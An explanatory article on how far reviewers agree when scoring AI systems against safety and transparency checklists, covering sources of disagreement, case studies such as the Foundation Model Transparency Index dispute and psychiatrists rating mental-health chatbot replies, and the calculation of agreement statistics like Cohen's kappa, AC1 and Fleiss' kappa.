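# Agreement between reviewers who apply safety checklists to AI systems: causes, measurement and consequences

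## What does it mean for reviewers of an AI system to agree?

Reviewer agreement is the degree to which people who apply the same checklist to the same AI system give the same answers. Outsiders learn much of what they know about AI companies' safety practices from checklists. A researcher, auditor or civil servant reads what a company has published about its model, answers each question on the checklist and combines the answers into a score or verdict. Customers, journalists and sometimes regulators rely on the result. If an equally careful reviewer would have reached a different result, it depends on the reviewer as well as the company.

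A reviewer is the person who answers the questions on the checklist, and each question is an item. Other terms for a reviewer in the literature are rater, scorer, coder, grader and annotator.

### Items to look up and items to judge

Reviewers can settle some items with a search. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly yes/no scoring of what AI companies disclose, includes the item "Are the model's weights openly released?" Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Two reviewers who answer differently can quickly resolve the disagreement by checking whether the weights are available to download. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also includes an item on whether the company describes its training data "in enough detail to be externally replicable". A search can't settle this item,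 because a reviewer has to decide what replication would take, how much detail is enough for it, and whether a vague paragraph about "publicly available sources" provides that detail.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, contains the same mixture. One item covers whether the developer's report gives the number of test questions, and another, a few lines later, covers whether it describes elicitation "in sufficient detail". (Elicitation is the prompting, tooling and other work testers do to draw out a model's best performance.) A reviewer can check whether the number is there, but whether the detail is sufficient depends on who is reading and what they want to do with it. Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024), written for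 medical software, has yes/no items that depend on words such as "adequate" and "well-defined". *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which covers companies' policies on catastrophic risk, has an indicator for "adequate safety margins" and warns that criteria this hard to measure objectively may produce inconsistent scores.

A detailed scoring guide reduces the need for judgement but does not remove it. The guide to the STREAM standard lists the elements that earn partial and full credit on each item. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three companies' reports. The three reviewers had all helped to write the standard, but they still felt that deciding whether a report met an item "unavoidably required some subjective judgement".

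A checklist could include only items that a reviewer can look up, such as the number of questions in a test. Reviewers would easily agree on these items, but the checklist would leave out much of what a reader wants to know. The number of questions, for example, is little help in judging whether the test was any good.

### The answer pair

The basic unit in any study of agreement is the answer pair, which consists of two reviewers' answers to the same item about the same system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives an example, although its two coders were scoring benchmarks (standard test sets for AI models) and not AI systems. One item concerned features that help users verify a model's output. Coder A gave HELM, a broad benchmark for language models, a 1, reasoning that its explanation metrics make a model's reasoning more transparent.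 Coder B gave it a 0, reasoning that those metrics serve researchers and that nobody had evaluated whether they are useful to ordinary users. Both coders considered the same metrics but disagreed about whether they counted as features that help users verify output.

When the answers are yes or no, every answer pair falls into one of four cells, which statisticians label a, b, c and d. Suppose, as an invented example, that two reviewers each answer 20 items about five systems. That makes 100 answer pairs:

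| | Reviewer 2: yes | Reviewer 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: yes** | a = 48 | b = 12 | 60 |
| **Reviewer 1: no** | c = 2 | d = 38 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The reviewers match in cells a and d, so their observed agreement is 86 out of 100. Reviewer 1 said yes and Reviewer 2 said no twelve times, while the reverse happened only twice, which suggests that Reviewer 2 is consistently stricter. Researchers call this tendency severity. If the fourteen disagreements had split seven and seven, observed agreement would still be 86%, but neither reviewer would look stricter overall, and the disagreements would more likely come from particular checklist items. The percentage alone doesn't show this difference, so a study is more useful if it prints all four cells. More elaborate measures of agreement start from the same four cells and differ mainly in how they allow for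 chance matches.

Some checklists have a middle answer. Reed and colleagues could mark an item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, so a table comparing two reviewers' answers has nine cells. Anyone who reduces it to four cells has to decide whether "partially satisfied" counts as a yes, and that decision can change the agreement figure.

### Agreement, consistency, reliability and validity

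People often confuse these four ideas. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, complain that researchers in health, psychology and education use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably, although the two are distinct. In their working definitions, agreement is the degree to which ratings are identical, and reliability is an instrument's ability to distinguish between the people or objects it measures. The same confusion appears in AI research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which sets out a scheme for scoring research papers, lists percent agreement under the heading "inter-rater reliability".

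Either of the two can occur without the other. The table below shows how many yes answers, out of 20, each reviewer gave each of five systems. The upper two rows show the same invented reviewers as before. In the lower two rows, the same reviewers score five very similar systems and differ on exactly one item per system.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 | Matching answers |
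|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Varied systems, Reviewer 1** | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 86 of 100 |
| **Varied systems, Reviewer 2** | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | |
| **Similar systems, Reviewer 1** | 17 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 95 of 100 |
| **Similar systems, Reviewer 2** | 18 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 17 | |

The reviewers never give the same total to any of the five varied systems, but they rank them in the same order. With the similar systems, they match on 95% of answers, but every system that one reviewer places ahead, the other places behind. The second group therefore has higher agreement but no reliability. Readers need reliability to tell whether one company discloses more than another, and agreement to tell whether a particular company met a particular item, because a ranking can be correct even if a company lost a point arbitrarily.

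The usual measure of reliability for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. The same amount of reviewer error therefore gives a high ICC when the things scored differ widely and a low one when they are much alike, as Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) point out in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an example from a related task, in which two AI models rated messages from group discussions. On some scales, such as respect for groups, the two models usually agreed on a message's score, but the ICC was still relatively low because most messages had received the same score and there was little variation between them.

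One reviewer's consistency over time is separate from agreement between reviewers, since a person can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with every colleague. To measure consistency, a researcher gives the same person the same documents twice, ideally far enough apart that the person has forgotten the first answers. The discussion study measured both. One model, Gemma 4, scored every message three times, which showed how consistent its scores were. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the same messages under identical instructions, which showed how far the results depended on the choice of rater. A reviewer's standards can also drift, which matters when a team applies a checklist over many months or repeats it each year, since a company's score may then fall because the reviewer has grown stricter.

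Validity is whether the checklist measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, uses the analogy of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, two reviewers might answer the item "Did the developer test the model for dangerous biological capabilities before release?" for five developers. Each developer's report has a table headed "Biology evaluation", so both reviewers answer yes all five times and agree perfectly. But all five tables give results from a university biology exam with no questions about making or handling dangerous pathogens, and none of the developers ran any other biological test, so the right answer is no each time. Two more reviewers with the same background would probably make the same mistake,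 which would increase confidence in the answers without making them more accurate. A virologist who looked up the exam would catch the mistake.

If an item has one right answer and two reviewers answer it differently, one of them is wrong. The 14 disagreements in the four-cell table would therefore include 14 wrong answers, but the 86 matches could be right or wrong. (Whether an item like the one about HELM has a single right answer is debatable.) So low agreement is good evidence of a problem, while high agreement is much weaker evidence that there is none. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* appropriately treats agreement in a pilot as evidence of "scorability", not as a validation of the instrument.

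Even correct answers may mean less than readers assume. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risk on whether they describe the required processes, not on whether those processes are well designed. They acknowledge that a company could score well for defining the capability level that triggers extra safeguards even if it set that level too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Similarly, McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. If two reviewers agree about a company's disclosures, that doesn't show that its model is safe.

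### Independent scoring, checking and adjudication

An agreement figure also depends on how the second reviewer reached their answers. In independent double scoring, two reviewers answer the same items and neither sees the other's answers until both have finished. Cochrane, which sets standards for systematic reviews of medical research, requires reviewers to extract outcome data from studies this way and to decide in advance how they will resolve disagreements. Its stated reasons are to reduce mistakes and limit the influence of one person's biases. Wan and colleagues used independent double scoring for every combination of company and item.

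Reviewers can share a scoring guide and train together and still be independent, provided that they practise on material outside the set they will review. In the procedure from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the second coder first takes part in a short calibration exercise on a paper outside the set and then scores a subset of the real papers. Scoring only a subset twice is common because it saves work. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), sixteen volunteers annotated reports on AI models, and pairs of them independently annotated a random sample consisting of 20 models in seven categories (140 answer pairs) and 250 items from evaluations that appeared after release. Because the sample was random, the agreement figure can be used to estimate agreement on the rest, whereas it would have been weak evidence if the organisers had picked the clearest reports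 for double annotation.

Checking is a different procedure, in which one person answers and a second reads the answers, usually with the reasons attached, and corrects what looks wrong. Stelling and colleagues used this procedure. One researcher gave the initial scores in three of the four areas and another did so in the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies. The Coalition for Health AI's form follows a similar sequence. A "Reporter" assembles the evidence and writes an explanation for each item, and a "Reviewer" then reads the explanation and marks whether the software meets the criterion.

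Having a second reviewer check the first reviewer's answers takes less work than having both score everything, and it catches slips. But it does not give a reliable measure of agreement, because an unchanged answer does not show whether the checker reached the same view unaided, found the written reasons persuasive, or thought the point too small to reopen. If a checker alters 5 answers in 100, the other 95 do not establish 95% agreement, because the same person might have answered 20 of them differently on a blank form. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a protocol for a review of medical studies, lists independence of ratings among the features that directly affect how a reader should interpret an agreement estimate.

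Adjudication then turns two answers into one. Wan and colleagues discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus. Reed and colleagues did the same in meetings of all three authors and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Other teams use a default rule. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses the lower score unless the paper being scored explicitly provides the evidence, and a similar conservative rule turned the split over HELM into a 0. Such rules are quick and predictable, but they lower final scores, especially for more ambiguous documents.

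Adjudication leaves a single answer to each item, so agreement has to be measured from the answers reviewers gave before the discussion. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests, as one way of applying its criteria, a Delphi study, in which graders submit grades, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then revise their grades. The revised grades may well be better, but they will also tend to be closer together, partly because some graders have persuaded others and partly because some have given way without being persuaded. Only the grades from before the workshop can therefore show how far graders agree when they apply the same criteria independently.

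## Why do careful reviewers give different answers about the same system?

Two careful reviewers may disagree for at least five reasons. They may have examined different objects or found different evidence. The wording of an item may not settle whether a borderline case counts. One reviewer may require more for a pass than the other. A reviewer's overall impression of the system may influence answers to items that should be judged separately. The two may also hold different values about what the system should do. In each case the scoring sheet shows only a yes next to a no, so a researcher needs the reviewers' reasons, or the pattern of answers across many items, to tell which reason applies.

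### Different objects and different evidence

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by a Stanford team in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 yes/no items, using one flagship model for each. For Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the team chose BLOOM-Z. Hugging Face had hosted BigScience, the research collaboration that built a large multilingual model called BLOOM. BigScience then made BLOOM-Z by training BLOOM further to follow instructions.

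*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert et al., 2023) argues that the index's team scored the wrong BigScience model. The team scored BLOOM-Z, but BigScience's flagship was BLOOM, which it built specifically to show how a team can develop a model transparently. According to the critique, the index's team therefore overlooked much of the documentation around BLOOM. Two reviewers who disagree about which model is under review can give different answers even if neither misreads anything.

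The critics also thought the team had confused models with hosted services. Some items concern the number of people a model affects, or the share of its applications in each market sector. A company that runs a model on its own servers can estimate these figures, but Hugging Face could not, because BigScience released BLOOM-Z for anyone to download. The critics counted more than ten items that could not apply to such a model. The Index's team had partly anticipated the complaint, writing that open developers can be fully transparent by stating how far they monitor use. The team also told the critics that it would give points to a developer that disclosed that it does not store or sell user data. The critics replied that researchers can't be expected to disclaim in advance everything someone might later criticise them for. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to opposite answers when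 the documentation doesn't address an item. Under the team's approach, a "no" can mean either that a developer is withholding its usage data or that it has none.

Other disputes were about evidence. BLOOM-Z lost a point for not disclosing who owned the computers used in training. The critics pointed out that the BLOOM-Z paper gives this information and that the model's documentation links to the paper near the top. The team's rule was to award a point if the documentation stated the information or explicitly pointed to it, so if the critics are right about the link, BLOOM-Z should have received the point. Anyone can settle this kind of disagreement by opening the paper. The critics' first version also wrongly said that the Index failed to distinguish models with downloadable weights from those without. They acknowledged in a revised version, published on the blog of the open-source AI research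 group EleutherAI, that the Index had an item for this, and they apologised.

The critics rescored BLOOM-Z at 87% in the first version and 85% in the revised one, while the best developers in the Index had scored only slightly above 50%. This gap of around 30 points doesn't measure agreement between two independent reviewers, because the critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, and they knew the published scores when they produced their own. Their total also combines different kinds of dispute. By their count, at least seven of the points depended on whether BLOOM-Z's licence, which restricts how people may use the model, counts as a disclosure of permitted users and behaviours. Both sides could read the licence, so they disagreed about what the items meant.

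Several models besides Hugging Face's were in dispute. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* reports that all ten developers responded to their scores and eight contested them. For the Index's next edition, six months later, the team had developers submit the information themselves, which makes it harder to miss a document. Double scoring is a weaker safeguard because both reviewers may overlook the same document.

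### Wording that leaves a boundary open

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework with ATLAS Aligned Rules*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) removed most of these problems before measuring agreement. Two assessors independently scored 15 security controls (protective measures such as access restrictions) in KServe and vLLM, two open-source packages for running AI models. They scored each control from 0, the weakest, to 3. Both used the same frozen copy of the code, and for each control they could use only files from a fixed list.

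The reviewers gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60.0%) and came within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for matches expected by chance, was 0.41 when only exact matches counted. Giving partial credit for near misses raised it to 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the amount of credit.

According to Huang and colleagues, the assessors tended to disagree when a project's documentation described a control but the code contained no dedicated file to prove it. For example, the documentation may say that the maintainers scan for vulnerabilities, although no automatic check stops unsafe code from entering the project. One assessor may give credit for the documented practice while the other wants proof that it is enforced. Both could be following the rules, because the list of permitted files for vulnerability scanning included both the configuration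 files of scanning tools and the project's written security policy.

Half of the twelve disagreements came from just three controls, on which the assessors differed for both projects:

| Control | KServe, Assessor A | KServe, Assessor B | vLLM, Assessor A | vLLM, Assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability scanning** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Published checksums for releases** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
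| **Incident response** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For checksums (short codes that let users confirm that nobody has altered a file) and incident response, each assessor seems to have settled on a reading of the control and applied it twice. For vulnerability scanning, A was stricter on KServe and more lenient on vLLM, so neither assessor was consistently stricter. Over all 30 cases, A's scores total 28 and B's total 31, with A scoring higher in five cases and B in seven. The disagreements therefore probably came mainly from unclear boundaries in particular controls rather than a difference in strictness, although 30 cases are too few to be sure.

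Huang and colleagues find the 96.7% somewhat reassuring, arguing that differences of one level are unlikely to dominate the final results. That argument wouldn't apply to a yes/no checklist, where a difference of one level can change the answer. If any score above 0 counted as a yes, their published scores would give 23 matches out of 30 (77%). If a yes required at least 2, they would give 25 (83%). The lowest boundary matters in their own framework too, because an attack gets the worst possible rating whenever one of the core protections against it scores 0. Seven of the twelve disagreements were between a 0 and a higher score.

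### What reviewers can observe and what they have to infer

If open boundaries cause disagreement, reviewers should agree more about what they can see directly than about what they have to infer. Two studies of model behaviour partly test this by reporting agreement for each field separately. Both cover single responses or task attempts, not a checklist for a whole system.

In *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), human annotators read records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. When several annotators labelled the same records, they agreed on 98.6% of answers about whether the agent had obviously misused a tool, for instance by calling one that wasn't available. They gave exactly the same score 91.5% of the time for the riskiness of the agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for helpfulness. Nearly a third of the helpfulness scores were at least two levels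 apart on a four-level scale. Annotators can see obvious tool misuse in the record, but to score helpfulness they have to decide what a good outcome would have been, and on a harmful task the most helpful behaviour may be to refuse.

The comparison is not entirely fair, since tool misuse was a yes/no question and annotators match by chance more often with two options than with four. Agreement was also high on the risk scores, even though they used the same four levels as helpfulness and needed judgement too. One likely explanation is that most tool calls were harmless. Fourteen of the 17 agent configurations in the study passed the safety threshold on more than 90% of tasks, so annotators could often agree by giving the top score.

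Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, offer a cleaner comparison, with two yes/no questions about the same responses. One was whether the model had refused a risky request or set a clear limit. The other was whether its response had moved the user closer to a harmful goal. A third field was an overall safety score from 0 to 4. The annotators were three language models, and the researchers then compared the final labels with the consensus of human annotators on 400 records:

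| Field | Kappa between pairs of AI annotators | Final labels matching human consensus |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal (yes/no)** | 0.74 to 0.82 | 77.3% |
| **Unsafe cooperation (yes/no)** | 0.49 to 0.61 | 76.5% |
| **Overall safety score (0 to 4)** | 0.16 to 0.50 | 40.4% |

The AI annotators agreed much more on the observable question than on the one that needed an inference, but in the human check this difference almost vanished. Wang and colleagues had deliberately included many borderline records in that sample, and a borderline refusal, such as a warning followed by partial help, may be as hard to classify as borderline cooperation. An item can therefore be easy to observe in typical cases but need judgement in the cases where reviewers are most likely to differ. The overall score had the lowest agreement in both comparisons, but it also had more possible answers.

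### Reviewers with different pass marks

Some reviewers disagree even when they have the same evidence and understand the item the same way, because one requires more than another before answering yes. The most detailed evidence on this, and on the influence of overall impressions and values, comes from mental health. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. As in the two studies above, the psychiatrists judged single responses.

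They scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, with a written description for each level. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on other responses and discussing their differences. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written which response, and gave 8,640 ratings in total. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

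Agreement was low on every factor. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater ran from 0.087 to 0.295, and by the convention that Jafari and colleagues used, anything under 0.40 is poor. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boundaries and disclaimers** | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| **Likelihood of harm** | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
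| **Size of potential harm** | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| **Correctness** | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| **Empathy and validation** | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| **Relevance** | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| **Practical next steps and encouragement** | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| **Active listening** | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Rater A was the most lenient overall, scoring higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was on the boundaries item, which measures how clearly a response explains an AI system's limits and recommends professional help when the user needs it. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. If this had been a yes/no item with a pass mark of 3, Rater A would have passed every response and Rater C would have failed more than nine in ten.

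Jafari and colleagues also report that when A gave a response a 4 for boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. C gave a 2 to almost everything, so this adds little. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, on which zero is the level expected by chance, was −0.203 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but alpha also falls below zero when one rater is consistently much stricter than the rest. The ICC for the same factor was slightly positive, which suggests that the raters' scores tended very weakly to rise and fall together.

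Rater C was the harshest rater on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on both harm factors, where a 5 means no foreseeable harm or no harmful content. Strictness alone therefore can't explain C's scores. Raising all of C's scores to correct for strictness would push the harm scores even further from the other two raters'.

### Overall impressions

A reviewer's strong general view of a system may influence their answers to separate items, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, someone impressed by a long, well-organised safety report might accept the developer's tests as adequate when the evidence is unclear. The checklist then has fewer independent items than it appears to.

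Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.914 between scores for the size of harm and scores for its likelihood, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They conclude that the psychiatrists relied on a general sense of risk and did not treat the two factors separately. They may be right, but the scales themselves would produce some of this correlation, because a harmless response should get a 5 on both. Average scores near the top of the scales suggest that many responses were harmless.

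Rater B's scores are better evidence of a halo effect. The correlation between B's scores for empathy and boundaries was 0.901, even though a response can be very warm without mentioning that it comes from an AI system. The other two raters scored the same responses, and their correlations were 0.397 for A and 0.051 for C, so the responses themselves can't have forced the two factors together. B's averages were also nearly flat, with all eight between 3.54 and 3.96. (C's very low correlation is less informative, because scores that hardly vary can't track anything else closely.)

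### Different values

Reviewers may also disagree about what a good system does. In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether a response would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. Rater C emphasised cultural context and the many facts about a user that are unavailable to a model.

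The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Rater C gave high scores only if the response "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional, and was surprised how few did. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is principled and not measurement error. They doubt that more training or discussion could resolve it, since one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care.

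This account has support on boundaries, because Rater C stated a specific rule that fits the scores. The rest of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

Reviewers disagree partly because of how the scale is worded. Level 2 for boundaries reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 reads "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". Neither fits a response that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends seeing a professional. Rater C could reasonably give it a 2 for the missing disclaimer, and Rater A could give it a 4 for the recommendation. The two may well have different values, but they would have had to improvise even if their values were identical.

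On the scale printed by Jafari and colleagues, high harm scores mean less harm. Yet they interpret C's high scores as a sign that C saw more potential for harm, and cite this as evidence of a coherent and demanding outlook. If C used the scale as printed, C thought the responses were less harmful than the other raters did, which doesn't fit that outlook. If C reversed the scale, the harm scores contain the kind of error that the study is meant to have ruled out.

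With only three raters, each outlook also belongs to a single person, so the study can't separate a school of thought from one psychiatrist's habits. The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings and analysed the interviews to explain patterns in the scores. People asked to explain past decisions can usually give a principle, whether or not it guided them at the time. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how much each psychiatrist would have disagreed with themselves, a limitation Jafari and colleagues acknowledge.

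The ICCs are also low partly because the scores varied little, as with the five similar systems in the earlier example. Average harm scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.78, which left little room for real differences between responses to appear. Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses to ADHD, which they attribute partly to different tolerance for risk. Scores lay on average 0.60 points from their mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. This difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The gap of 1.69 points between A and C on boundaries, however, is large.

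Mental health may also be an especially hard area for reviewers to agree on. In field trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, clinicians' agreement on some conditions was as low as a kappa of 0.20, even though they were seeing real patients. Checking whether a company has published a document is easier.

The study therefore gives good evidence that one psychiatrist applied a different standard on one factor, but it does not establish how much of the remaining disagreement was principled. A more direct test would split the boundaries factor into two questions, first whether the response says that it comes from an AI system, and then whether it needed to. If A and C gave the same answers to the first question but disagreed on the second, a difference in values would be a much more likely explanation than unclear wording.

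## How are agreement figures for yes/no answers calculated?

The invented table below has 100 answer pairs, with yes and no about equally common. Its four cells are enough to calculate all the usual agreement figures for two reviewers.

| | Reviewer 2: yes | Reviewer 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1: yes** | a = 40 | b = 9 | 49 |
| **Reviewer 1: no** | c = 6 | d = 45 | 51 |
| **Total** | 46 | 54 | 100 |

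### Observed, positive and negative agreement

Observed agreement is (a + d) divided by the total, which is 85/100 or 0.85. This figure doesn't show whether the reviewers agree as well about yes as they do about no. Two other figures do:

- Positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 80/95 = 0.84
- Negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c) = 90/105 = 0.86

The formulas count individual answers instead of pairs. The reviewers gave 95 yes answers between them (49 and 46), and for 80 of these the other reviewer also said yes, so a yes answer picked at random has an 84% chance of being matched by the other reviewer. An assessor will care most about positive agreement if a yes earns a company public credit, but negative agreement matters more if a no leads to a finding against the company.

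Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that observed agreement is an average of agreement on yes and agreement on no, weighted by how common each answer is. It therefore mostly reflects agreement on the more common answer. They also warn about the Jaccard coefficient, which ignores cases where both reviewers answered no and divides a by a + b + c. Here it is 40/55, or 0.73. At least one medical author has called it "the proportion of agreement", so two studies could report 73% and 85% agreement from identical answers.

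Positive agreement can be calculated even when d, the number of joint noes, is unknown, because its formula doesn't include d. This is useful when two reviewers read a safety report and each list every omission they notice, without a fixed set of items, because nobody can count the omissions that neither of them listed. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* deals with the same problem in medical imaging and shows that kappa approaches positive agreement as the number of joint noes becomes very large.

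### Allowing for chance

Two people who answered by tossing coins would still match about half the time. Chance-corrected figures allow for this with a common formula:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The agreement figure is the amount by which the reviewers' agreement exceeded the level expected by chance, divided by the most it could have exceeded that level. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level expected by chance, and a negative result means less agreement than expected by chance.

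Nobody observes the expected agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that it follows from a model of how people would have answered without any real agreement between them, and each coefficient uses a different model. Vanbelle and colleagues explain three of the models with coins:

- For Cohen's kappa, each reviewer tosses their own biased coin, which lands on yes as often as that reviewer really said yes. Both coins land on yes with probability 0.49 × 0.46 and on no with probability 0.51 × 0.54. These add up to 0.501.
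- For Scott's pi, both reviewers toss the same biased coin. It lands on yes at the pooled rate p, the share of all 200 answers that are yes, which is 0.475. Expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², or 0.501.
- For PABAK, both toss a fair coin, so expected agreement is always 0.5.

Gwet's AC1 uses a different argument, set out in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020). Two reviewers match by luck only if at least one of them is guessing, and a guess between two answers matches half the time. The data can't show how often reviewers guess, so the statistician Kilem Gwet approximated this rate by 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when yes and no are equally common and falls towards 0 as one answer becomes more common. Multiplying this rate by one half gives an expected agreement of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.499 here.

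| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Value here | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cohen's kappa** | From each reviewer's own yes rate | 0.501 | 0.700 |
| **Scott's pi** | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.501 | 0.699 |
| **PABAK** | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| **AC1** | 2p(1 − p) | 0.499 | 0.701 |

The choice of coefficient hardly matters, then, when yes and no are about equally common. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter by Gwet, has a table in which the reviewers' yes rates are further apart, at 55% and 40%, and all four coefficients are still between 0.49 and 0.52. The coefficients can differ widely when one answer is much more common. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to calibrate language models' judgements, annotators said yes to one question only 11.8% of the time, and their answers gave a kappa of 0.411 but an AC1 of 0.846.

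Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting a coefficient of 0.70 in terms of disagreements. The reviewers disagreed on 15% of pairs, whereas coin flips would have produced disagreement on about 50%. The reviewers therefore disagreed about 0.3 times as often as expected from coin flips, and 1 − 0.3 gives 0.7. The coefficient does not mean that the reviewers were right, or that they matched, 70% of the time.

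Statisticians still argue about which model of chance makes sense. Gwet objects that Cohen's kappa multiplies the reviewers' yes rates, which gives the probability of a match only if their answers are independent, and the answers of two competent reviewers are not. A defender of kappa could reply that the coins are only a benchmark and aren't meant to describe how reviewers answer. AC1 also has a weakness, because its approximation puts the rate of guessing in the table above at 99.75%. That is hard to believe of two people who matched on 85% of answers, so the rate is better read as a convention than as an estimate. Vanbelle and colleagues add that AC1's expected agreement equals the expected disagreement under Scott's pi, which critics consider conceptually misleading. Since no model is clearly right, Menzner and Leidner sensibly advise researchers to choose one before they see the results.

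### Three or more reviewers

With three reviewers, "agreement" could mean that all three gave the same answer, that a majority did, or that a typical pair did. The invented answers below, from three reviewers of one system, show how much this matters:

| Item | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Matching pairs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| **2** | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
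| **3** | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| **4** | yes | no | no | 1 |
| **5** | no | no | no | 3 |
| **6** | no | no | no | 3 |

The three reviewers all gave the same answer on four of the six items, or 67%. Three people answering yes or no always produce a majority, so the 100% figure for majority agreement does not measure how much they agreed. Of the 18 pairs of answers (three per item), 14 matched, or 78%. Most studies average over pairs in this way.

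Fleiss' kappa uses the average agreement over pairs of reviewers as the observed agreement in the common formula. It calculates expected agreement from the pooled yes rate, so despite its name it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Nine of the 18 answers are yes, so expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.778 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.56. The coefficient often called Conger's kappa extends Cohen's by keeping a separate yes rate for each reviewer.

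Vanbelle and colleagues recommend the pooled version when different reviewers score different systems, and Cohen's approach when the same reviewers score every system.

### Missing answers

Fleiss' kappa in its standard form requires the same number of answers to every item. Real projects often have gaps, because a reviewer runs out of time or a file fails to save. Krippendorff's alpha can handle them. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

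alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

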